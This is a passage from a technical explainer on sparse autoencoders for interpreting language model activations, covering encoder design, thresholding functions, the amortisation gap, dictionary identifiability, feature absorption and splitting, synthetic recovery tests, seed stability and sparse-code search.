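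The penalty includes the factor $\|d_j\|$, the length of the basis vector, because it would otherwise favour long vectors, as in sparse coding. Many other versions fix the lengths at 1. Evtimova and LeCun (2021), in *Sparse Coding with Multi-layer Decoders using Variance Regularization*, instead penalise any unit whose values vary too little over a batch of inputs. This also works when the decoder has several layers, so no unit has a single basis vector whose length could be fixed.

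### One step of ISTA

The encoder is closely related to ISTA. Starting with every unit at zero, ISTA's first update is $S_{\eta\lambda}(\eta D^\top x)$. If codes cannot be negative, soft thresholding turns into a ReLU, and the update becomes

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(\eta D^\top x - \eta\lambda)$$

This is an SAE encoder with $W = \eta D^\top$ and every bias equal to $-\eta\lambda$. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) derives SAEs this way, then learns $W$ and $b$ freely to make up for some of the accuracy lost by stopping after one step.

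The three-vector dictionary shows how much accuracy the encoder can lose. With $\eta = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the encoder gives $(1.2, 1.6)$ the code $(0.55, 0.75, 0.95)$, the same as ISTA's first step. All three latents are active, although the input is just $2d_3$. Later ISTA steps move the weight from $d_1$ and $d_2$ to $d_3$, but the encoder has no further steps.

A higher threshold would solve the problem for this input but not for every input. The dot products here are 1.2, 1.6 and 2, so any threshold between 1.6 and 2 leaves only $d_3$. But the input $d_1 + d_2 = (1, 1)$ has dot products of 1, 1 and 1.4, so the same threshold would switch off every latent. A threshold shared by all three latents has to be below 1 to keep $d_1$ and $d_2$, and it then keeps $d_3$ too. Keeping the two largest values doesn't work either, because $d_3$ has the largest.

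Learned weights and separate biases help, but they can't always solve the problem. Suppose that features are either absent or present with strength 1, and that the possible inputs are $d_1$, $d_2$, $d_3$ and $d_1 + d_2$. Before the ReLU, latent 3 computes a weighted sum plus a constant. Since

$$d_3 = 0.2\,d_1 + 0.4\,d_2 + 0.4\,(d_1 + d_2)$$

and the three weights add up to 1, the latent's value for $d_3$ is a weighted average of its values for the other three inputs. If it is positive for $d_3$, it is positive for at least one of the others. So a latent that detects $d_3$ must also fire for an input that doesn't contain it, whatever its weights and bias. A search over on/off codes would get all four inputs right. (Running ISTA to the end would not, because the L1 penalty prefers the wrong pair for $(1, 1)$. It does get $2d_3$ right.)

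*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives the general form of an optimal L1 code. Each latent is a weighted sum followed by a ReLU, with encoder weights that match the decoder, but active latents with overlapping vectors must also inhibit it, as in the locally competitive algorithm. A plain encoder lacks this inhibition, but it can still be optimal if the basis vectors are orthogonal, and in some slightly looser cases.

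This pushes training toward dictionaries with little overlap. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, found that the dot products between basis vectors in standard SAEs cluster sharply around zero. They built an SAE whose encoder runs matching pursuit, subtracting each chosen vector's contribution from the input before choosing the next, and its dictionary contained more closely aligned vectors. So the encoder affects which features an SAE finds as well as how accurately it detects them. If a network stores "Christmas" and "December" along similar directions, an SAE with a one-pass encoder may learn directions for them that are further apart than the network's.

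### How neurons became the data

In 2010 Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun trained a network, LISTA, to approximate ISTA in a few steps. ISTA's update multiplies the current code by one matrix and the input by another, then applies a threshold. ISTA computes these matrices from the dictionary, while LISTA learns them (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, 2026). Evtimova and LeCun's encoder is a version of LISTA that allows only non-negative codes. It learns to predict the codes found by an iterative method, which starts from the encoder's guess and is penalized for moving away from it. An SAE drops the iterative method and trains the encoder only through the reconstruction.

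Andrew Ng's lecture notes on sparse autoencoders followed in 2011. In 2013, Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey introduced the k-sparse autoencoder, which keeps only the $k$ largest hidden activations. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) notes that early SAEs trained directly on images and learned features such as edges, much as Olshausen and Field's model had.

Olshausen and Field's sparse code represented photographs and was a theory of what neurons do, so neuroscientists could compare its units with recordings of real cells. Sparse autoencoders for language models instead represent the activity of artificial neurons, using latents that exist only in the autoencoder. Nothing in a language model corresponds to a latent as directly as a real cell could correspond to a unit in Olshausen and Field's code, so the evidence has to come from what the latents respond to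 and what happens when researchers change them.

Autoencoders were not an obvious choice for this. In May 2023, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* compared SAEs with full dictionary learning. The company's researchers had found SAEs more fragile and more sensitive to their settings, but thought they were better at finding only true features. According to O'Neill and colleagues, the worry behind this preference is that a more powerful method might extract features the network itself doesn't use. Later in 2023, Anthropic applied an SAE to a one-layer transformer, and Cunningham and colleagues applied SAEs to other small language models. By 2024 there were SAEs with 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet and 16 million for OpenAI's GPT-4.

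### Shrinkage and the choice of threshold

SAEs differ mainly in how they turn the encoder's weighted sums into a sparse code. Zhu and colleagues show that three common choices each give the best non-negative code under a different penalty, provided the basis vectors don't overlap.

| Sum before the threshold | ReLU, $\lambda = 0.1$ | JumpReLU, $\lambda = 0.1$ | TopK, $k = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 2 | 2 |
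| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ReLU corresponds to an L1 penalty and subtracts $\lambda$ from every value it does not set to zero. A trained encoder can cancel this subtraction with larger weights, but the penalty in the loss still favors smaller values, so the values still shrink. Gated SAEs avoid this shrinkage by using one computation that determines whether a latent fires and another that sets its value.

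JumpReLU corresponds to an L0 penalty, which adds $\lambda$ to the loss for each active latent, regardless of its size. Dropping a value $u$ adds $u^2/2$ to the error, so keeping it lowers the loss only if $u^2/2$ is greater than $\lambda$. The threshold is therefore $\sqrt{2\lambda}$, or 0.45 for $\lambda = 0.1$, and values above it pass through unchanged. In practice, each latent learns its own threshold. Because the gradient of L0 is zero almost everywhere, training uses an artificial gradient that treats the jump as a narrow ramp.

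TopK has no penalty to cause shrinkage, but it activates the same number of latents for every token, whereas JumpReLU lets the number vary.

Zhu and colleagues argue that this explains why JumpReLU and TopK outperform ReLU. It explains the shrinkage well, but their derivation covers a single step from zero, and with overlapping vectors a single step doesn't minimise the loss under any of the three penalties. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) replaces the fixed function with a trainable ratio of polynomials, which adds 20 parameters to a pretrained SAE. In three language models, it reconstructed activations better at the same sparsity than the ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs it started from.

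All three standard choices also exclude negative values, which classical sparse coding allows, so a feature with two opposite poles, such as male and female, needs two latents. AbsTopK, proposed by Zhu and colleagues, keeps the $k$ values furthest from zero, whatever their sign. In tests on four language models, it reconstructed activations better than TopK and JumpReLU, and one latent was positive for "man" and negative for "woman".

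However, such pairs may be uncommon. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) trained signed SAEs with 16,384 latents and compared them with non-negative ones twice as wide, at three places in each of two models. The signed SAEs reconstructed about equally well and had far fewer dead latents. But when the researchers checked the latents without knowing which method had produced them, they rarely found an opposition they could name between a latent's positive and negative sides. Signs therefore seem to save space mostly by letting unrelated features share a latent, which makes latents harder to interpret.

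### Current scale and practice

Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. Larger SAEs wasted more of their capacity. The share of dead latents, which did not fire once in 10 million tokens, was 2%, 35% and 65%, so the largest SAE had about 12 million live ones. (A latent for a concept that appears less than once in 10 million tokens would also count as dead.)

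Most open SAEs are smaller, but there are many more of them. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a collection for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, following earlier collections for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. The collection covers three places in every layer of the two smaller Qwen3 models. They used JumpReLU with an L0 penalty. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, they compared dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, with 80 or 160 active per token.

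They evaluated the SAEs by the share of variance explained and by how much worse the language model predicted text when the reconstruction replaced the original activations. Doubling the number of active latents hardly changed the variance explained but generally improved the predictions, so a reconstruction with a small error can still lack information the model uses. The larger dictionary was less reliable than the smaller one for the outputs of attention layers, so adding latents doesn't always help.

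### The amortisation gap

The amortisation gap is the loss in quality from using a one-pass encoder instead of a separate optimisation. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that this gap can't be zero when there are more features than dimensions. Specifically, for any $k \geq 2$, no encoder made of one matrix and a ReLU recovers every code with up to $k$ active features, even with enough dimensions for compressed sensing to recover them all.

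The proof goes as follows:

1. Activate one feature at a time. For feature $i$, latent $i$ has to give the right value, and every other latent has to receive zero or less before the ReLU.
2. Activate features $i$ and $j$ together. The encoder's sums are linear, so latent $i$ receives its own value plus whatever feature $j$ contributes to it.
3. Latent $i$ still has to give the right value, so feature $j$ must contribute exactly zero. The same holds for every pair.
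4. The table of contributions from $m$ features to $m$ latents is therefore zero everywhere except on the diagonal, which gives it rank $m$.
5. But every contribution passes through the $n$ dimensions of the activation vector, so the rank is at most $n$, which is less than $m$. This is a contradiction.

In the three-vector example, the encoder vector of latent 1 would have to be at right angles to both $d_2$ and $d_3$. Those two vectors span the whole plane, so only the zero vector qualifies, and a latent with that vector never fires.

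The theorem is about exact recovery of every possible code. O'Neill and colleagues point out that the earlier results in which a simple encoder succeeds apply to typical codes or to encoders that start close to the true dictionary. An encoder could therefore fall short of exact recovery and still make only tiny errors in practice. Experiments are needed to measure how large the errors are.

Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, extended the result to any encoder that computes each latent by applying a function to one weighted sum. Assuming on/off features and random noise, they showed that such an encoder can't give the exact probability that a feature is present if the feature's vector overlaps another feature's vector without being parallel to it.

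Their example is a lawn that could be wet from rain or a sprinkler. A wet roof is evidence of rain, so it makes the sprinkler less likely, even though the sprinkler never wets the roof. This effect is called "explaining away". How much the roof matters depends on how wet the lawn is, since a dry lawn already rules out the sprinkler. A single weighted sum combines the roof and lawn evidence in a fixed ratio, but the correct ratio changes with the input. The result covers ReLU and JumpReLU but not TopK, where each latent also depends on the others because they compete for the $k$ places.

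### Synthetic tests of the gap

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions and 3 features active at a time. They paired each true feature with a learned one and averaged the absolute correlations, so a perfect score is 1.

When encoders were trained on the true codes, one with a wide hidden layer scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE's encoder. When the true dictionary was known but not the codes, optimising each code separately gave the best score. When both were unknown, sparse coding recovered the codes more than 10% better than the other methods, including an SAE whose codes were optimised afterwards with the dictionary fixed. Sparse coding and the encoder with the wide hidden layer both learned dictionaries about 10% better than the SAE's.

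The tests with nothing known used only 1,024 training inputs. This favours sparse coding, which solves for each new input's code separately, over an encoder that must generalise from a small sample. The researchers also tried 1,000 features in 200 dimensions with 20 active, and 500,000 inputs, but only in the version with known codes. There, the deeper encoders' lead over the SAE was slightly larger. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, sparse coding still led, but by less.

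### Better inference on language models

The same researchers then trained three models on layer 9 activations from GPT-2 Small, an older OpenAI language model whose activation vectors have 768 dimensions. Each model had 16,896 latents, 22 per dimension, and was trained on 406 million tokens. The first was an ordinary SAE with a ReLU and an L1 penalty, the second had an encoder with a hidden layer of 8,448 units, and the third ran 100 steps of sparse inference based on the locally competitive algorithm.

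| Encoder | Reconstruction error | Active latents per token | Dead latents | Median interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer (SAE) | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| With a hidden layer | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Sparse coding, 100 steps | 0.070 | 18.6 | 0% | about 0.6 |

To score interpretability, the researchers picked 500 latents at random from each model. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent based on the ten tokens that activated it most strongly and the output words it promoted or suppressed most. A second copy of the language model used the explanation to predict which new examples would activate the latent. The score is the F1 of these predictions, which is 1 if they are all correct.

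Sparse coding had a clear advantage in the synthetic tests, but not in these results. It used about half as many active values as the SAE and had higher error, so the two can't be ranked on reconstruction. The count of 18.6 excludes values below $10^{-5}$, because none of the sparse coding values were exactly zero. O'Neill and colleagues attribute the low interpretability score to their unoptimised implementation. They can't yet explain why the deeper encoder did so well.

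The deeper encoder's high score is good evidence that an encoder doesn't have to be simple for people to understand its latents. It doesn't show that the network uses the features those latents represent. A powerful encoder could compute a clear concept from information scattered across an activation vector, and its latent would score well even if no later layer ever combined that information. O'Neill and colleagues reply that activations are themselves the product of many layers of computation, so there is no reason to expect one simple layer to decode them. That is a fair point about accuracy, but finding out whether the network uses a latent requires changing the latent and observing the output.

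Other researchers have made the encoder deeper in ways that stay closer to ISTA. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) repeats the encoder's update five times with a learned matrix that lets latents influence each other, and reports similar results with 3 to 10 steps. According to Vafaii and colleagues, iterative inference has had mixed results on language models. They also cite an experiment by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, who replaced an SAE's encoder with an iterative method and kept the learned dictionary. This still failed to recover the true features, so the problem was mainly in the dictionary. This makes sense because the dictionary learns from the codes that the encoder produces during training, and correcting the codes afterwards doesn't fix the dictionary.

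Vafaii and colleagues therefore changed both the encoder and the learning rule. Instead of using an encoder, their model, BeFOND, takes several steps to infer the probability that each on/off latent is present, and overlapping latents inhibit each other during these steps. Its learning rule makes the model learn rare features as fast as common ones. They trained BeFOND on layer 12 activations of Gemma 2 2B for 50 million tokens, with dictionaries of up to 524,288 latents.

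At the largest size, BeFOND scored 0.827 on a test of whether changing latents alters one attribute of an entity without altering the others. The best one-pass SAE with the same training budget, a variant of TopK, scored 0.748. When a single latent was used to classify texts, BeFOND's accuracy was 0.789, against 0.774 for the best one-pass SAE. BeFOND matched Google's published SAE of the same size on this second test after training on about 6 million tokens, whereas Google's was trained on 8 billion.

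This is the strongest evidence so far that one-pass encoders limit SAE performance on real language models, although it comes from one layer of one model. It doesn't show that iteration alone is enough, since a simpler iterative model in the same study scored 0.685 and 0.751, below the one-pass SAEs on both tests. Much of BeFOND's gain may come from its learning rule, and it needs more computation per token.

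### SAE codes and sparse distributed representations

SAE codes and sparse distributed representations (SDRs) are both long lists with few active units, but the units serve different purposes.

| | SDR | Sparse coding | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | On or off | Graded, often signed | Graded, usually not negative |
| How a code is found | Units compete, and those with the highest counts win | Optimisation for each input | One pass through a learned encoder |
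| How units get meaning | From the input bits they connect to; the whole set identifies the item | From their basis vectors | From their decoder vectors; people name them by reading the inputs that activate them |
| Objective | Even use, stability and resistance to noise, with no single loss | Reconstruction and sparsity | Reconstruction and sparsity, averaged over the training data |
| What shared active units mean | The items are similar | The inputs use the same basis vectors | The inputs use the same decoder vectors, or both contain very common latents |

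*Creating Intelligence* (2026) defines SDRs so that each element carries some meaning but may also take part in unrelated patterns. An SAE latent that did this would count as a failure, because an SAE is meant to give each latent its own single meaning.

Overlap is also a less reliable measure of similarity for SAE codes than for SDRs. In the three-vector dictionary, $(0, 0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ share no active unit, but both reconstruct the input $(0.6, 0.8)$. If an encoder gave one input the first code and a nearly identical input something close to the second, their overlap would make them look unrelated. SDRs have no dictionary that could reconstruct the input, so they can't be compared by what they reconstruct.

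The SDR calculation of chance overlap can still be applied to an SAE. O'Neill and colleagues' SAE had $m = 16{,}896$ latents, with about 36 active per token. If the active latents were chosen at random, two tokens would share an average of $36^2/16{,}896 \approx 0.08$ latents, and only about one pair in 17,000 would share three or more. By this calculation, a few shared latents would be strong evidence that two tokens have something in common.

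But latents differ greatly in how often they fire. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) compared three kinds of SAE with 32 active latents per token. The median latent fired on 0.24% to 1.10% of tokens, depending on the kind, and some fired on more than 10%, Sun and colleagues' threshold for calling a latent dense. Suppose 20 of the 16,896 latents fire on 30% of tokens each, and the other 30 or so active latents are spread evenly over the rest. The 20 common latents alone add $20 \times 0.3^2 = 1.8$ to the average overlap, which rises from 0.08 to about 1.85. Two tokens that share two latents may then share only these common ones.

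Latents also fire together, which makes large overlaps between two independently chosen tokens far more likely. The average overlap doesn't change, because it depends only on how often each latent fires. For example, if the 16,896 latents came in groups of six that always fired together, with six groups active on each token, the average overlap would still be 0.08. However, two tokens would share at least six latents in one of every 79 pairs, compared with about one in 9 billion if the latents were independent.

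Real groups are looser than this, but they exist even when all units are about equally common. Iacus and Qi (2026), in *ISBC*, trained an encoder to turn the embeddings of 127,600 news articles (vectors that summarise each text) into 16 on/off bits, with about 6 on for each article. Training penalised bits that were on too often or too rarely, and each bit ended up on for 34% to 40% of articles. The bits still fell into three groups that tended to be on together, and the grouping was the same when the researchers repeated the analysis with different random seeds. The most common pattern covered 1.08% of the articles, more than 80 times what it would cover if the articles were spread evenly over all patterns with six bits on.

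Features that often occur together also make an SAE harder to train. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) reports that, in simulations with Gaussian features, an SAE clearly recovered the features only if their co-occurrence rate stayed below a critical value. So the random patterns that SDR theory assumes are also the easiest case for an SAE, and real text is less like them than a low L0 suggests.

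### On/off features

Forcing an SAE's activations to be 0 or 1 would make it more like an SDR. A good reason to try this is that a latent's strongest activations often have an obvious meaning while its weak ones do not, so the exact values may carry information that the latent's label leaves out. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of a latent that fired strongly inside Python docstrings but weakly in all sorts of text.

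They added a step after TopK that sets every surviving value to 1 and trained the result on SmolLM2, a family of small language models. Most of their tests used transcoders, which have the same design as SAEs but predict the output of one part of the network from its input. The on/off latents had higher interpretability scores on average, but replacing the network's own activity with the on/off version harmed its predictions more.

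The gain in interpretability also disappeared when Quirke and colleagues weighted each latent by how often it fires. Some on/off latents fired on more than half of all tokens and had no clear meaning, while no graded latent in the same layer fired on more than 10%. The researchers suspect that the information from the weak activations moved into these frequent latents, and that some mixing of meanings may be impossible to remove.

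This could happen with a feature that has whole-number strengths from 0 to 7. Representing it takes at least three on/off latents, with decoder vectors of lengths 1, 2 and 4 along the same direction. The latent for 1 is then on at strengths 1, 3, 5 and 7. If all eight strengths are equally likely, it is on half the time, and a reader wouldn't find "odd strength" as a concept in the text. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that its on/off features may split a continuous property, such as a colour value, into several. On/off codes suit properties that are either present or absent. For other properties, the difficulty shifts from interpreting the latents' values to interpreting the latents themselves. BeFOND also has on/off latents, but it reduces this problem by using the probability that each one is on, which is a graded number.

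### Searching with sparse codes

Sparse codes are also useful in search, where it matters less whether each latent has one meaning. Modern search systems turn each text into a dense vector and find the documents whose vectors are most similar to the query's. With sparse codes, a system can instead list the documents that activate each latent, as a book's index lists the pages for each word, and check only the lists for the query's active latents. Park and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, built such an index from the latents of an SAE trained on the dense vectors, keeping only the strongest latents for each passage.

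Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Latent Terms* that Park and colleagues' method was much less accurate than the dense search it started from. Their own method applies the SAE to each token before the search model combines the tokens into one vector. The SAE has 32,768 latents, with 16 active per token, and is trained only to reconstruct activations on general web text. To represent a document, they add up its token codes and take the square root of each latent's total. A 200-token document can therefore activate at most 3,200 latents, or about 10%, much like a union of SDRs.

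They rank documents with BM25, a formula from the 1990s that is normally applied to word counts. It gives more weight to terms that occur in fewer documents. In a collection of a million, a latent found in 1,000 documents gets a weight of 6.9, while one found in 100,000 gets 2.2. The latents' frequencies resembled those of words in a natural language, with a few very common and most rare. BM25 is designed for such a distribution, so the uneven firing rates that spoil the SDR arithmetic do no harm here.

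This search was more accurate than the original dense search for both single-vector models tested. It was far better on LIMIT, a benchmark that tests the limits of single vectors. On that benchmark, the best single-vector models find under 10% of the relevant documents in their top 20 results, while BM25 on ordinary words finds over 95%. The token vectors evidently hold information that is lost when the model combines them into one vector. Larger dictionaries, more training data and more active latents made little difference.

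Other methods train the codes directly for search. *Beyond Matryoshka* (2025) adds one sparse layer on top of a frozen model that produces dense vectors. It trains the layer both to reconstruct those vectors and, through a contrastive loss, to bring the codes of related items closer together and move unrelated ones apart. The codes had around 32 active units. With 4 or fewer, more than 80% of the units went dead and accuracy fell sharply. *CSRv2* (2026) reports reducing the dead units to 20% with a revised training method. Its codes with 2 active units were about as accurate as the earlier ones with 8, or as dense vectors with 32 dimensions.

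Some researchers want to use the latents to explain search results as well as produce them. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) retrieves medical documents by comparing the TopK codes of the query and the documents, and interprets the latents to explain why a document matched. These explanations depend on the latents being labeled correctly, which accurate retrieval alone doesn't guarantee.

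## Whether the learned features are the true ones

An SAE's latents must match features the network has if they are to explain it correctly, though a search index built on them can work well without such a match. Nobody has a list of a trained network's features, so researchers can't check the match directly. They have instead worked out when data determine a unique dictionary, and tested whether SAEs find features planted in artificial data and give stable results on real data.

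### When data determine a dictionary

A dictionary is identifiable if any other dictionary that explains the data equally well differs from it only in the order and scale of the basis vectors. Reordering the vectors only renumbers the units, and doubling a vector while halving its unit's values leaves every reconstruction the same. Identifiability requires more than a unique code for a known dictionary, because the basis vectors are unknown too.

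Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that sparse data can determine a dictionary under these conditions:

1. Each input is an exact sum of at most $k$ of the $m$ basis vectors, each multiplied by some value.
2. Two different codes with at most $k$ active units never give the same input.
3. The data contain enough varied inputs for every possible set of $k$ active units.

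Any dictionary of $m$ vectors that also rebuilds every input with at most $k$ active units is then the original dictionary, reordered and rescaled.

The proof is short for $k = 1$. Suppose the three-vector dictionary from earlier produced the inputs $(3, 0)$, $(0, 2)$ and $(3, 4)$, each with one active unit. Any other three-vector dictionary that uses one unit per input must contain a vector parallel to each input. No two inputs are parallel, so its vectors must be $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ up to order and length.

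For larger $k$, the proof uses the spaces spanned by groups of inputs. If $k = 2$, all inputs made from features A and B lie in one plane, and all inputs made from A and C lie in another. The two planes meet in a line along the direction of A.

The number of inputs needed can be very large. With 200 basis vectors and five active units, there are about 2.5 billion possible sets of active units. Six random inputs for each set are enough, or about 15 billion in total. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, showed that as few as $m$ sets can be enough (200 in this case), although their proof requires many more inputs per set. The sets only have to be chosen so that, for each unit, no other unit appears in all the sets containing it.

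They also allowed for noise and for a learned dictionary of the wrong size. If the noise is small enough, the error in the recovered basis vectors is at most proportional to it. To illustrate the wrong size, suppose 100 true features are arranged in a 10-by-10 grid, and the 10 active features are always one whole row or one whole column. Each feature is the only one its row and column share, so these sets identify every feature. If a learned dictionary has 110 vectors and fits the data with 10 active units, it must contain at least 90 of the true vectors, up to noise.

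### How the conditions fail

If A and B always occur together, every set that contains A also contains B, so no two planes meet in A's line. Any two non-parallel vectors in the plane of A and B can then rebuild the inputs just as sparsely, as long as negative values are allowed. More data of the same type doesn't show which pair is the true one. Peng and colleagues need a similar assumption for their result that small dictionaries recover the most common features. In the basic version, for every pair of features, some inputs must contain one without the other.

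If $k$ is set too high, the dictionary is also no longer unique. The three inputs above determine the dictionary if each code may use only one unit. If each code may use two, any two non-parallel vectors in the plane can rebuild all three inputs, so the data give no reason to prefer $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$. In general, an overcomplete dictionary can meet the second condition only if the inputs have at least $2k$ dimensions. Setting $k$ too low forces one unit to stand for several features, which is why Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's autoencoders mixed features that tended to occur together.

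Finally, training may not find the dictionary even if the data determine it. The theorems compare dictionaries that already fit the data, but training minimizes a nonconvex loss and can stop at a local minimum. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* proves that the L1 problem becomes convex when the dictionary is wide enough, which eliminates these false minima. For $N$ inputs, $N(N+1)/2$ latents are enough, or about half a million for only 1,000 inputs. But widening the dictionary also refines the latents until every input direction has its own latent, and then there is no reason to call the latents features.

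Some recent proofs cover the training objective itself. Cui and colleagues (2026) showed that SAEs recover extremely rare features whose directions never have a positive dot product with each other. Tang and colleagues (2025) showed that only the true features minimise an approximate loss, which is valid when features are sparse enough. Both results assume that the data are sparse sums of features. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* drops this assumption and derives properties of any dictionary that minimises the L1 objective. It concludes, among other things, that no latent in such a dictionary turns on only while another latent is on. Real concepts, however, often occur only when another does, as "dog" does with "animal".

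### Absorbing, splitting and breaking up features

The L1 penalty favours a combined basis vector if one cause is almost always present with the other, as in the earlier example of two merged causes. "Animal" and "dog" are such a pair, because every dog is an animal. A dog latent that points halfway between the two directions can therefore rebuild dog inputs by itself, at a lower penalty than two separate latents. The animal latent then fires for cats and horses but not for dogs.

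Researchers call this feature absorption. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of a latent for words that start with L, which may stay off for "lion" because another latent covers that word. The general latent looks correct on almost every example a person would check, so anyone who uses it as a detector will miss the exceptions without knowing there are any.

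In feature splitting, the general latent disappears entirely. A small SAE may have one latent for base64, a way of writing data as plain characters. In a larger SAE, researchers found three latents in its place, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII in base64 text. The reason is the same as for dogs. If every piece of base64 text contains one of the three specific features, each specific latent can absorb the general feature, which makes a general latent redundant. Splitting is therefore poor evidence that the network lacks a general concept of base64.

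The objective can also merge features that have no hierarchy. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time, but nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", need only one active. The uniqueness theorem doesn't exclude the nine, because it compares dictionaries of the same size. Merging works here because "blue" and "square" always have the same strengths when they occur together. If the two strengths varied independently, no single vector could rebuild every blue square exactly. Peng and colleagues' theorem assumes such variation, and it isn't known how much of it real features have.

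Some features take more than one direction to represent. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) studied the circles on which language models represent the days of the week. They call a two-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation separates it into two parts that are independent or never occur together. The circle of weekdays approximately meets this definition, because a day's position along one axis narrows down its position along the other.

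An SAE tends to break such a circle into pieces. For example, if seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 and latents can't be negative, four latents pointing up, down, left and right can reconstruct every day. But the second day, at 51°, needs two of them, with values of 0.62 and 0.78. If each day has its own latent, one with a value of 1 is enough. The sparsity penalty therefore favours seven latents, and no single latent shows that the days form a cycle.

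Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined this for curves and surfaces, which they call manifolds. An SAE can represent a curve with a small fixed group of latents that together span the space the curve lies in, or with many latents that each cover one stretch of it. In synthetic data with 128 dimensions, an SAE with 512 latents came closest to the small-group solution when about four were active. With more active latents, many redundant ones fired for each point and became less specific. In language models, the researchers found a mixture of the two solutions. This makes it harder to steer a model, because changing one latent pushes the activation off the curve instead of along it.

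### Recovering features that researchers planted

Artificial data provide the most direct test because researchers know the true dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) placed 3,200 features along random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 features in each input. They trained four types of SAE with the correct number of latents (3,200) and the correct target number of active latents (20). The types were TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK (which limits the number of active latents across a whole batch of inputs instead of for each one) and Matryoshka (which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size).

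When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a latent with a cosine similarity (the dot product after scaling both vectors to length 1) above 0.8. To match real activations more closely, the researchers then varied how often features occurred, from about 3 in a million inputs to 6 in 100. All four types explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

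TopK succeeded with equal frequencies, so the data contained enough information, and the other three failed because of their objectives or their training. But the test is demanding. By Bruckstein and colleagues' threshold for L1 minimisation, 100 dimensions allow only about 14 active features out of 3,200, so 20 would be hard to decode even with the true dictionary. The three failing types might do better on an easier problem.

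In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained SAEs on data with 256 known features in 64 dimensions, about eight of them active at a time, to find out when an SAE recovers all the features and when it merges parents with children, such as "animal" and "dog". Standard ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty did neither in 200 training runs. They reconstructed the inputs almost perfectly, but the typical true feature had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to 0.7 with its nearest latent, and the share of active latents was 10 to 28 times the true value.

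Another 3,300 runs with a faster training method gave no full recoveries and no merges, though a third of them had too few latents to succeed. Doubling the training time for one setting raised the typical similarity from 0.727 to 0.729. The strongest penalty also did worse than the next strongest, so weak penalties may not be the only problem. This is good evidence that a dictionary can be wrong even when the reconstruction error is small, but weaker evidence about the SAEs people now use, because Plascencia didn't test TopK, the only type that succeeded in the other study.

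In a two-feature case with exact sparse coding, theorists have proved that the best dictionary merges a parent feature with its child. The trained SAEs did not merge features this way, so a theory of the best possible dictionary may not predict what training produces.

Synthetic tests can show that a method fails even under favourable conditions, but they can't show that it works on a real network, because they assume that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, which is one of the things in doubt.

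### Changing the random seed

On real activations, researchers can at least check whether an SAE learns the same features when training starts from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They paired the latents one to one to maximize their average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

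"Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" reports that SAEs differing only in their random seed shared only 42% of their latents, and only 30% for SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of an average SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight, and the latents that fired least often were the least likely to have one. Agreement fell with more latents or more active latents and rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of GPT-2 with smaller L1 SAEs found that over 90% of latents were shared.

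If the data determined one dictionary and training found it, every seed would give the same result. The test shows that at least one of these conditions fails, but it can't show which. The unmatched latents may still be meaningful. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation predicted its activity well. The SAEs may have learned different subsets of a much larger set of real features.

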